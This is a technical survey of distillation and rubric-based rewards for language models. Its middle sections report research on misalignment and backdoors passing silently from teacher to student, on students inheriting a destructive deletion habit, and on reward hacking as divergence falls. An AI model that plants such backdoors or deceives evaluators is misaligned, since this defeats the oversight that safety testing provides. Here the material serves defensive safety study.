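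### Loss of variety

Because reverse KL is mode-seeking, the student can lose some of the teacher's variety. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* measures this loss using *entropy*, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and grows as its probability spreads over more options. An entropy of 1 nat is roughly that of an even choice among 2.7 tokens. On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's entropy was at least 1 nat for 18.5% of the tokens it wrote, compared with 6.8% for a Qwen3-1.7B student distilled from it.

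Uncertainty is often appropriate in mathematics, for instance when several methods might solve a problem. A student that always picks the same method gains little from repeated attempts.

The paper's remedy, EOPD, adds a second term to the loss wherever the teacher is uncertain:

loss = reverse KL + forward KL if the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8,

loss = reverse KL otherwise.

Forward KL is mode-covering, so it preserves the alternatives. The additional term applies to about 15–20% of positions. The table shows the gains over ordinary on-policy distillation across six mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points:

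| Student | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.8 | +5.1 |

The gains are larger in the second column, as we would expect if the student had kept more methods to try. Where the variety appears also matters. Rewarding the 1.7B student for entropy at every position kept its overall entropy about as high as EOPD did, but the student matched the teacher less closely at uncertain positions and had lower average accuracy on all four benchmarks in that comparison.

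Zhang and colleagues later tested EOPD against a method of their own. In six mathematics comparisons with ordinary distillation, EOPD raised average accuracy in two and the best-of-eight score in three. Their method targets the replacement problem directly by using forward KL where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, whether or not the teacher is uncertain. It raised average accuracy in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.5 points, and made each training step at most 7% slower. Each paper's results favour its own method, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

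A student can produce less varied outputs than its teacher and still be able to solve as many problems as it could before training. Distillation slightly raised the share of AIME problems that Alibaba's student solved at least once in 64 attempts. Zhang and colleagues report an apparent counterexample, in which distillation lowered a 4B student's best-of-eight score from 71.5% to 67.2% while raising its average accuracy. However, on each benchmark the "before" score corresponds to a whole number of solved problems and the "after" score does not, so the two were probably calculated differently. That difference could account for some or all of the drop.

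### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher. A learned reward model, by contrast, may give high scores to text that nobody would want. Over whole responses, reverse KL reaches zero only when the student's output distribution matches the teacher's, so a student can't reach a perfect score through behaviour that the teacher lacks.

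A student can learn to write like its teacher without learning to write well. If a teacher gets 30% of answers wrong, a perfect copy will also get 30% wrong. In the reverse distillation experiments, JustRL lost its skill in mathematics because it learned to match its teacher.

Training also ends well before the student matches its teacher perfectly, and until then the student can agree closely with the teacher on bad text. Fu and colleagues describe a student that kept writing after it reached an answer, repeated "wait" and eventually produced malformed text. The teacher gave many of these tokens a high probability. After a text has repeated a phrase several times, another repetition is a good prediction, even if the text is worthless. Zhang and colleagues found that a teacher seldom repeated itself when it started from the original prompt, but did so more often when it continued the student's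 response from near the point where the student had begun to loop.

A student can get worse even as its divergence from the teacher keeps falling. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 models only on competition problems that the student currently failed. Accuracy on these problems fell in all eight configurations, while the KL divergence from the teacher continued to fall. If rises and falls were equally likely and the configurations independent, all eight would move in the same direction by chance only 0.8% of the time, but configurations that share models and problems are unlikely to be fully independent. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when training did not concentrate on failures.

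When divergence and accuracy fall together, the result fits the usual meaning of reward hacking, in which the measured reward improves but the quality it stands for does not. Calling the reward "unhackable" is therefore too strong, except in the narrow sense that only a perfect copy of the teacher can get a perfect score. Developers need to track other measures, such as accuracy and the share of responses that finish. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with mismatched end markers, the falling completion rate revealed the collapse, while overlap with the teacher stayed high.

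## What passes from teacher to student besides skill?

Distillation trains a student to predict what its teacher would write, and a teacher's writing reflects its preferences and habits as well as its skills. The student can pick up some of these traits even from text unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and writes number sequences, and a filter removes any that refer to cats. Researchers then train the student copy with SFT on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. Afterwards, the student names cats more often when asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

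More worrying traits can pass in the same way. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a *misaligned* teacher, one that tends to give unsafe or untruthful answers, passed this tendency on through numbers, code and reasoning. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student share a base model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

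### Scores carry traits too

In on-policy distillation, a teacher's unwanted traits may reach the student even though the student never trains on the teacher's text, because a trait also changes the teacher's probabilities. Suppose (with invented figures) that loving cats raises the teacher's probability for the digit 7 at some point in a sequence from 10% to 11%. Whenever the student writes a 7 there, the token gets an advantage of ln(0.11/0.10) = +0.095. The digit has no connection with cats, but the two models started with the same parameters, so a change that brings the student's digits closer to the teacher's may also bring its other answers closer.

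*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports this kind of transfer when the teacher and student share a base model. After on-policy distillation on about 5,000 of its own samples, every student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a control student did. The median increase ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal.

Unlike a favourite animal, misalignment is a harmful trait for a student to pick up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of passing it from teacher to student. They made each teacher by using SFT to train an aligned model on 4,100 bad responses of one kind, such as harmful medical advice. Such narrow training is known to make a model misbehave on other subjects too. The student was the original aligned model, and it learned from the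 teacher on 240 harmless prompts with about five responses each.

Two of the methods used the teacher's responses, after a language model had filtered out any that looked unsafe or incoherent. One was SFT, and the other matched the teacher's full next-token distributions using forward KL. The third was on-policy distillation with reverse KL on the student's sampled tokens. The table shows the percentage of test responses that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over all teachers:

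| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.1 | 46.5 | 49.8 |
| SFT | 29.8 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| Off-policy, full distributions | 39.9 | 36.0 | 39.7 |
| On-policy, sampled tokens | 41.2 | 36.5 | 38.9 |

On-policy students reached 78–79% of their teacher's misalignment rate, while SFT students reached 54–57%. Training on the student's own text therefore transferred more misalignment than SFT did in this comparison.

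Most of the transfer must have come through responses that looked harmless, rather than through the teacher rewarding occasional harmful ones. When Askin and colleagues removed the student's harmful responses before each update, which discarded 15–20% of the samples, the rates hardly changed (39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it for Llama).

The choice of prompts mattered much more. The 240 prompts asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, the same kinds of task on which the teachers had learned to misbehave. When Askin and colleagues used mathematics problems instead, the misalignment rate for on-policy Llama students fell from 67.2% to 24.5% in a test on four kinds of request, even though the mathematics set supplied six times as many responses. Some misalignment still transferred, since the original model's rate was 6.7%. With mathematics problems, on-policy distillation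 also no longer transferred more misalignment than SFT, which produced a rate of 25.6%.

In one off-policy test, the student's misalignment depended much more on which model scored the responses than on which model wrote them. A student whose teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring was misaligned 52.8% of the time, and 51.7% of the time when the responses came from a different misaligned model, trained on bad sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher and the medical model wrote the responses, the rate was 12.8%.

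### An aligned teacher can undo the damage

Askin and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training a misaligned student on the same 240 general prompts with the original model as its teacher. All three methods brought the student back close to the original model's level. In figures reported with the off-policy tests, the misalignment rate fell from 75.3% to 0.4% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% for Qwen3-14B. Off-policy training with an aligned teacher repaired students even when the training text was the harmful responses that had misaligned them.

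Realignment was nearly complete, while misalignment transferred only in part. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive safety training before the experiment made good behaviour easier to restore than to remove. The realignment procedure is close to the one Thinking Machines used to restore forgotten instruction following, and it also requires a clean earlier version of the model. The misalignment in these students came from a single pass over a few thousand examples, so a trait acquired over much more training might be harder to remove.

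Ordinary safety training may not fully remove what a student picks up from its teacher. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Qwen3-32B that differed in how readily they accepted a risk of harm to people to reach a goal. They then trained smaller models on each version's correct answers to science and reasoning questions. Later preference training made all of the students more careful, but those taught by the version that accepted harm more readily still avoided harm less often than those taught by the unmodified Qwen3-32B. The rates were 39% versus 52% for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% versus 73% for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

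### Different model families, and a single score

Tang and Yen's students had different base models from their teachers, which makes their results a test of how far transfer depends on a shared one. The table shows how often each student avoided harm in management scenarios that set a business goal against people's safety:

| Student and method | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Difference |
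|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 28.4% | 35.8% | 7.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, SFT | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy | 33.4% | 42.5% | 9.1 |

In Tang and Yen's experiments, both methods transferred the disposition between model families, but on-policy distillation transferred less of it than SFT. Askin and colleagues found the opposite when teacher and student shared a base model. Tang and Yen did not set out to compare the two methods, and their on-policy runs had to estimate scores across different vocabularies, which may have weakened the signal. SFT also transferred less of the disposition from a teacher built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and almost none when that teacher's student was Granite.

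A small number of tokens carry part of the signal. At about 2% of positions, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding these positions from the SFT loss reduced the difference between students by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy on held-out questions. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the difference.

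A trait can pass from judge to student even when the reward is a single number per response. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used GRPO to train models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to write lists of numbers or made-up words. The reward was the log-likelihood of each list under a judge, which was the student's own base model with a preference for some animal. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, text type and animals, the student's preference shifted measurably towards the judge's. The shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative probability of two animals' names, and the paper detected no transfer from judges of another model family. The result does not show that rubric graders pass on traits, because this reward is more like a teacher's score than a grader's verdict on a criterion.

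### Using the same route for safety

If a teacher's scores can pass on bad behaviour, they should be able to pass on good behaviour too. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with SafeLM-1.7B, a model whose developers rewrote unsafe web documents before pretraining on them. Safety learned in pretraining tends to survive later fine-tuning, whereas safety added in post-training often wears off, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. But SafeLM is weak in other respects, so Shang and colleagues wanted to transfer only its safety to its conventionally pretrained counterpart, SmolLM2-1.7B.

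The student wrote responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and SafeLM scored them with a top-k reverse KL. A second term in the loss trained the student on general instructions to protect its usefulness. Because the prompts were about safety, this was ordinary teaching and not subliminal learning. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

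| | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with the same post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy distillation | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |

All four models looked safe before fine-tuning. After it, the student from off-policy distillation was no more robust than a model given only safety post-training, while the student from on-policy distillation kept most of the teacher's robustness without losing general ability. The two runs differed in divergence as well as in the source of the text, because the off-policy run used forward KL, so some of the gain may come from the divergence. On-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety post-training didn't help either, and attack success after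 fine-tuning was 15.8%.

SafeLM also improved the safety of students larger than itself. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 18.7% with safety post-training alone. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. But when at least 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the SmolLM2 student was no safer than one with ordinary safety training, while SafeLM remained much safer. All of this evidence comes from the method's developers and involves only one teacher.

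Safety can also come from a document. PolicyAlign, a method from Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, is a form of self-distillation in which the privileged information is a written safety policy:

1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. The model under training answers each request twice, with and without the policy in its context. The program keeps the requests for which the model, without the policy, finds its own answer much more probable per token than the policy-guided one.
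3. The model trains on the remaining requests by self-distillation, with a reverse-KL loss.

Wu and colleagues tested three models. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| SFT on examples based on the policy | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
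| GRPO with a reward based on the policy | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6 |

PolicyAlign also had the lowest average attack success on the other two models, and refused fewer harmless requests than any other safety method. Its attack success was less than one percentage point below GRPO's on all three models, so the reduction in needless refusals is the clearer gain.

The student, which no longer sees the policy, was safer than the same model with the policy in its prompt. Nearly all of the difference comes from jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards. With the policy in its prompt, the model complied with under 1% of direct harmful requests but with 33% and 43% of the requests in two jailbreak tests. PolicyAlign reduced the jailbreak figures to 12% and 15%. Perhaps training on many requests made following the policy a general habit,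 which is harder to disrupt with clever wording than a model's ability to follow a policy in its prompt.

### Triggers that ordinary tests miss

Safety distillation relies on the teacher being as safe as it looks. A model with a *backdoor* misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a clean student inherits a backdoor from its teacher, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for both.

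The students inherited the backdoor, provided that some of the training prompts also contained the trigger. When 3% of those prompts contained it, students that shared a base model with their teacher complied with about 67% of triggered harmful requests at 3 billion parameters and about 50% at 7 billion. Both complied with under 5% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, less often than before distillation, so a standard safety evaluation would have shown an improvement.

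As a defence, Luo and colleagues capped how large a positive or negative score any token could receive, which makes each update smaller. The cap can be applied without knowing the trigger. It delayed the transfer in several settings where few prompts contained the trigger, but did not reliably prevent it.

### Larger models, and what to check

The largest student in these on-policy experiments, Askin and colleagues' Qwen3-14B, inherited about the same share of its teacher's misalignment as the two smaller models. The effect therefore shows no sign of weakening between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

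A little evidence on larger models comes from SFT. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained agents on harmless tasks completed by a teacher with a habit of deleting things, after a filter had removed every example that mentioned deletion. Given an ambiguous task, a 14-billion-parameter student chose a destructive action first 33.1% of the time, against 3.8% for the untrained model. At 32 billion parameters the figures were 22.8% and 6.6%. Larger models might be less susceptible, but two sizes can't establish a trend when results for an 8-billion-parameter student ranged from 9% to 60% across training runs.

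We can only infer from these results what happens in models many times larger. One reason for concern is that developers of such models often distil from specialists that started as copies of the student, and traits transfer most reliably when teacher and student share a base model. However, researchers deliberately gave most of the teachers in these studies a trait, and a specialist trained on mathematics or code may have much weaker traits.

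Inspecting the training text is the check with the least evidence behind it. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, misalignment passed through filtered responses, and in Dang and colleagues' experiments, neither keyword filters nor a language model auditor stopped the deletion habit. Testing the teacher's behaviour is more informative, but the tests have to cover more than refusals. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher complied with harmful requests about as often as the original model (5.5% against 4.5% on one benchmark), yet avoided harm in the management scenarios only half as often. Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment depends more on the type of task than on the subject, which is a reason to test advice, tutoring and summaries separately rather than test many topics with one type of request.

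The student needs testing as well, ideally against a control student trained the same way by an unmodified teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes shifted more on a related trait than on the teacher's own trait, so a test for one known trait can miss the change. If a student has a backdoor, even a broad set of tests may miss it unless one includes the trigger. Developers who distil from someone else's model therefore also need to know who trained it and on what data, and to control where their own training prompts come from.

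## How is a rubric turned into a reward, and does training on it work?

Rubric rewards replace the teacher's token probabilities with a grader's verdicts on written criteria.

Developers trained models against written standards before they used rubrics for individual prompts. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model critiqued and compared responses using one fixed list of principles for every prompt, and this provided the feedback for training. Shan and Shao credit OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) with showing that developers can combine natural-language rules and use them directly as a reward, particularly for safety behaviour.

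General principles have to suit many prompts, so they can require an accurate answer but can't specify which answer is accurate. Criteria written for a single prompt can include that detail. Evaluators were the first to use such criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria from clinicians. In the same year, researchers began to train models on rubrics of this kind.

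### From verdicts to a reward

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Each training prompt comes with a rubric. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault.
2. The policy writes a group of rollouts for the prompt.
3. The grader reads each rollout and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion.
4. A program combines the verdicts into one number.
5. GRPO compares the numbers within the group and updates the policy.

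Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, give the common formula for step 4:

R = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks.

Suppose the prompt asks about chest pain. The rubric gives positive weights to saying when to call an ambulance (5), listing other symptoms to watch for (3) and using plain language (2), and a negative weight to naming an unsupported diagnosis (−4). The absolute values of the weights add up to 14.

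| Response | Desired criteria met | Fault | R | R minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ambulance, plain language | No | 11/14 = 0.79 | +0.21 |
| B | All three | Yes | 10/14 = 0.71 | +0.14 |
| C | Other symptoms | No | 7/14 = 0.50 | −0.07 |
| D (empty) | None | No | 4/14 = 0.29 | −0.29 |

The group mean is 0.57. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, the advantages become +1.10, +0.73, −0.37 and −1.46.

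Response B scored above the group average, so GRPO makes all of its tokens more probable, including the unsupported diagnosis. The grader identified this fault, but the summed reward doesn't show which criterion the response failed. The policy learns to avoid the fault only if, over many groups, responses without it score higher than similar responses with it.

A rubric can also contain many criteria that don't distinguish between responses. In the groups that Yazdani and colleagues examined, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every rollout. Those criteria add the same amount to every reward in the group, so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. At these rates, only about two to five criteria in a ten-criterion rubric affect how the rollouts rank.

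### What is an empty answer worth?

The formula above gives credit for avoiding a fault, so an empty response earns 0.29. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source program for grading with rubrics, subtract a penalty for committing one instead:

R = (weights of desired criteria met − absolute weights of faults committed) / (sum of positive weights),

with any result below 0 raised to 0. The positive weights in the example add up to 10. The table adds a fifth response, E, which lists other symptoms and names an unsupported diagnosis.

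| Response | Credit for avoiding faults | Penalty for committing them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| D (empty) | 0.29 | 0 |
| E | 0.21 | 0 (−0.1 before the cut-off) |

GRPO gives responses A to D the same advantages under the credit rule as under the penalty rule, even though the credit rule seems to reward silence. The credit rule adds 4 points to every response's score and divides the total by 14 instead of 10. Subtracting the group mean removes the extra points, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the penalty rule's advantages would be 1.4 times as large as the credit rule's.

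The cut-off at zero does matter. Response E scores lower than an empty response under the credit rule, but the two tie under the penalty rule, where further faults don't lower a score that is already zero. A policy that often produces responses scoring zero therefore gets no signal to make them less bad.

The choice of rule also affects reported average scores. Under the credit rule, a response that does almost nothing scores high on a rubric that lists mostly faults, so averages from different rubrics or papers may not be comparable.

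### An experiment with 40,000 rubrics

The best-known test of rubric rewards is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper introduces two sets of about 20,000 prompts, one in medicine and one in science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. Language models wrote the criteria from reference answers and put each into one of four categories. In the weighted sum, an *Essential* criterion counts 1.0, an *Important* one 0.7, an *Optional* one 0.3 and a *Pitfall* (a common mistake) 0.9.

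One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric's two Essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending about 150. Its three Important criteria are explaining why the first dose is partial, showing the calculation, and using the patient's data accurately. It also has one Optional criterion, and one Pitfall for leaving out the risk of overcorrection.

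Suppose a response applies the formula, uses the patient's data accurately and then recommends all 780 at once with no warning. It meets one Essential and one Important criterion, so it earns 1.7 of a possible 5.3, or 0.32. The instructions for writing these rubrics define an Essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid. In the weighted sum, however, missing the correct dose lowers the reward by only 19% of the maximum, and a response can make up for that by meeting two Important criteria.

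Gunjal and colleagues compared this *explicit* sum with an *implicit* method, in which the grader sees the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The program rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. With a single overall rating, the grader can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, whatever else the response gets right. The grader also makes fewer judgments, since a group of 16 rollouts needs only 16 ratings, compared with about 120 verdicts if it checks each criterion separately.

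In exchange, developers lose the record of which criteria a response failed, and they have to trust the grader to weigh the criteria sensibly. Ratings are also coarse, so with 16 rollouts and ten possible ratings, some rollouts must tie.

### Did the rubrics help?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They compared rubric rewards with two kinds of rating on the same ten-point scale. The grader received only the prompt and the response for a *direct* rating, and also received the reference answer for a *reference* rating.

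The implicit method gave the best results. In their ICLR 2026 paper, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over direct ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A fixed rubric of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

The gain varies a good deal with the set-up. Gunjal and colleagues tested four grader models and found that rubric rewards beat direct ratings by 0.1 to 4.7 points. The lead was largest for the smallest grader, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and almost absent for the 14-billion-parameter one.

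They also trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench itself and evaluated on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO with direct ratings | 23.9% |
| GRPO with reference ratings | 31.7% |
| GRPO with implicit rubric ratings | 35.9% |

The rubric method beat direct ratings by 12.0 points here, but showing the grader a reference answer closed 7.8 points of that gap. Ratings given with a reference answer are the fairer comparison because the rubrics came from the same references. That leaves 4.2 points attributable to the rubric format. In the main experiment, Gunjal and colleagues describe the rubric method's lead over ratings with a reference as small but consistent.

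In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and scored HealthBench, so some of the gain there may come from learning what that grader scores highly. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, where each question has one correct letter, but the gain there is modest. A 7% relative gain on a score of 35% is about 2.5 points. None of the baselines used a reward model trained on preferences, so the experiment shows that rubrics improve on a grader without a rubric, but not that they improve on preference learning.

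### Do the weights matter?

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubric to see which ones helped:

| Rubric | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 37.2% |
| Without category labels | 38.8% |
| Without Pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Having more criteria seems to help, but labelling their importance does not seem to. These differences may be partly noise. The complete rubric scored 37.2% in this table and 35.9% in the previous one, apparently with the same method and data, and most of the differences are hardly larger than that 1.3-point gap.

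Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the Pitfalls made no difference because it is hard to predict a model's typical mistakes. Inconsistent wording is another possible reason. The Pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a bad response, one that "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. A Pitfall in one of the science rubrics describes a good one, which must not treat a covalent acid as an ionic compound. Both have a weight of −1 in the data. The explicit sum adds points when a response meets a Pitfall, which is correct only if every Pitfall describes good behaviour. If a grader read the bicarbonate criterion literally, a response would therefore gain points for omitting the warning. A grader that rates the response as a whole is more likely to guess what the author meant.

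### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

A weighted sum can also give quite different responses the same score. In the chest pain example, a response that only says when to call an ambulance earns 5 points, as does one that lists other symptoms in plain language but never mentions an ambulance. If neither commits the fault, both get 9/14, and GRPO does not favor one over the other.

Yazdani and colleagues borrow a solution from educational testing. *Item response theory* estimates a pupil's ability from which questions they answered correctly, so two pupils with the same total mark can get different estimates. In the method for rubrics, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the probability that a response of quality z meets criterion j is

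P = Φ(a_j · (z − b_j)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a_j controls how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and criterion, and it continues to train on the grader's verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts on a response, with a mild pull towards zero.

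Take three criteria of equal weight, with difficulties of −1 (easy), 0 (medium) and +1 (hard). With a = 1 throughout and a standard normal prior for z, the rewards are:

| Criteria met | Share of points | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 1/3 | −0.34 |
| Hard only | 1/3 | −0.25 |
| Medium and hard | 2/3 | +0.25 |
| Easy and medium | 2/3 | +0.34 |

With some curves, the value of a criterion depends on which others the response meets, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce it. If a response fails most criteria, meeting a hard one is stronger evidence of quality than meeting an easy one, while if it meets most of them, failing an easy one is stronger evidence against it than failing a hard one. The logistic curve, which the Bradley–Terry model uses, is an exception. It ranks responses in the same order as a weighted sum with the discriminations as weights.

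RRT can also reduce the amount of grading. A criterion is most informative when its difficulty is close to the quality of the rollouts. For a = 1, a criterion that half of the rollouts would meet carries 0.64 units of Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity, while one that 98% would meet carries 0.12. The program can therefore have the grader check the most informative criterion first, update its estimates of quality, and use them to choose the next criterion.

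Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics, with GPT-5.5 as the grader, and measured the share of criteria that the policy met:

| Reward | Criteria met, average over four datasets |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.0% |
| Weighted sum | 73.4% |
| RRT | 75.1% |

POW3R, a simpler method, keeps the weighted sum but gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ. It achieved a little over half of RRT's gain over the ordinary weighted sum. RRT gave no clear benefit over the weighted sum with two other policies, scoring 0.2 points lower with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 higher with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so it is hard to say how much of the 1.7-point gain would recur.

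The reduction in grading may be the more useful result. When the program chose half of each prompt's criteria by how informative they were, RRT came within 0.1 points of a weighted sum that used all of them. A weighted sum over a random half lost 2.3 points. Grading was the longest measured part of a training step, and grading half as many criteria made steps 24–29% shorter on the medical and science prompts.

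RRT ignores the weights in the rubric, a drawback that its scores don't capture. A criterion about calling an ambulance counts according to how well it separates good responses from poor ones, regardless of how much harm omitting that advice could cause. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. Rubrics with criteria for both brevity and completeness violate that assumption, since improving one tends to make the other worse. For safety requirements, a weighted sum with a strict minimum might work better, though neither Gunjal and colleagues nor Yazdani and colleagues tested one.

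### Other evidence from training

A small experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch shows that rubric training can require few resources and that a single run is hard to interpret. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. They used 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria each, and held out 81 of the prompts for validation. The prompts came from AdvancedIF, a 2025 benchmark and training method by He, Li and colleagues for following complicated instructions, in which experts check the criteria.

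Training ran for 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, and required roughly 95,000 verdicts. The grader cost about $12 in total, or around a hundredth of a cent per verdict.

The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. Reward hacking probably did not cause the fall, since a policy that exploited the grader would raise the measured reward. Unstable optimisation is a more plausible cause, but one run is not enough to confirm it.

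On the validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Responses also became a third shorter, so longer responses do not explain the higher score. Rao and Callison-Burch picked step 25 because it had the best validation score of ten checkpoints, which exaggerates the gain. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement was in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

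Other teams report that rubric training helps on tasks outside the rubrics, or at least does no harm there. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used thousands of rubrics to train a model for open-ended tasks, and report better writing, including creative writing, with no loss of reasoning ability. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The grader could consult supporting material that the policy never saw, a form of privileged information that here affects only the score. Their Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics. It also improved on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to the documents. These improvements are better evidence of general learning than the rubric score, because they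 do not depend on the grader's opinion of the model's writing.

Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards. A program that checks only the final answer accepts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, so some researchers use rubrics to penalise the faulty steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one team that used verifiable rewards for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either reward alone.

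Shan and Shao list DR Tulu and Step-Audio-R1.5 as models trained with rubric rewards. DR Tulu is a research agent trained with GRPO on rubrics that change during training. Step-Audio-R1.5 is an audio model whose criteria describe acoustic qualities. A preference reward model, rather than a weighted sum, turns these criteria into the reward for GRPO.

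## Where do the criteria come from?

A policy trained on a rubric learns whatever the criteria reward, so a missing or badly worded criterion becomes part of its training. A usable criterion has four properties:

- *A grader can check it from the prompt and response alone.* It states any fact the grader needs.
- *It covers one thing.* A criterion that joins two requirements gives no credit for meeting only one.
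- *It matters to quality.* Otherwise the policy spends effort on something no user wants.
- *It separates the current model's responses.* A criterion that every rollout passes has no effect on GRPO's updates.

Some common faults have simple repairs:

| Faulty criterion | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Names the capital of Canada | The grader has to know the answer | Says that the capital of Canada is Ottawa |
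| Names Washington as the first US president and says he served two terms | Two requirements in one | Split it into two criteria |
| Defines convergence | A wrong definition can pass | State what the definition must say |
| Does not suggest treating a severe allergic reaction at home | An empty response passes | Require the response to tell the reader to call an ambulance |

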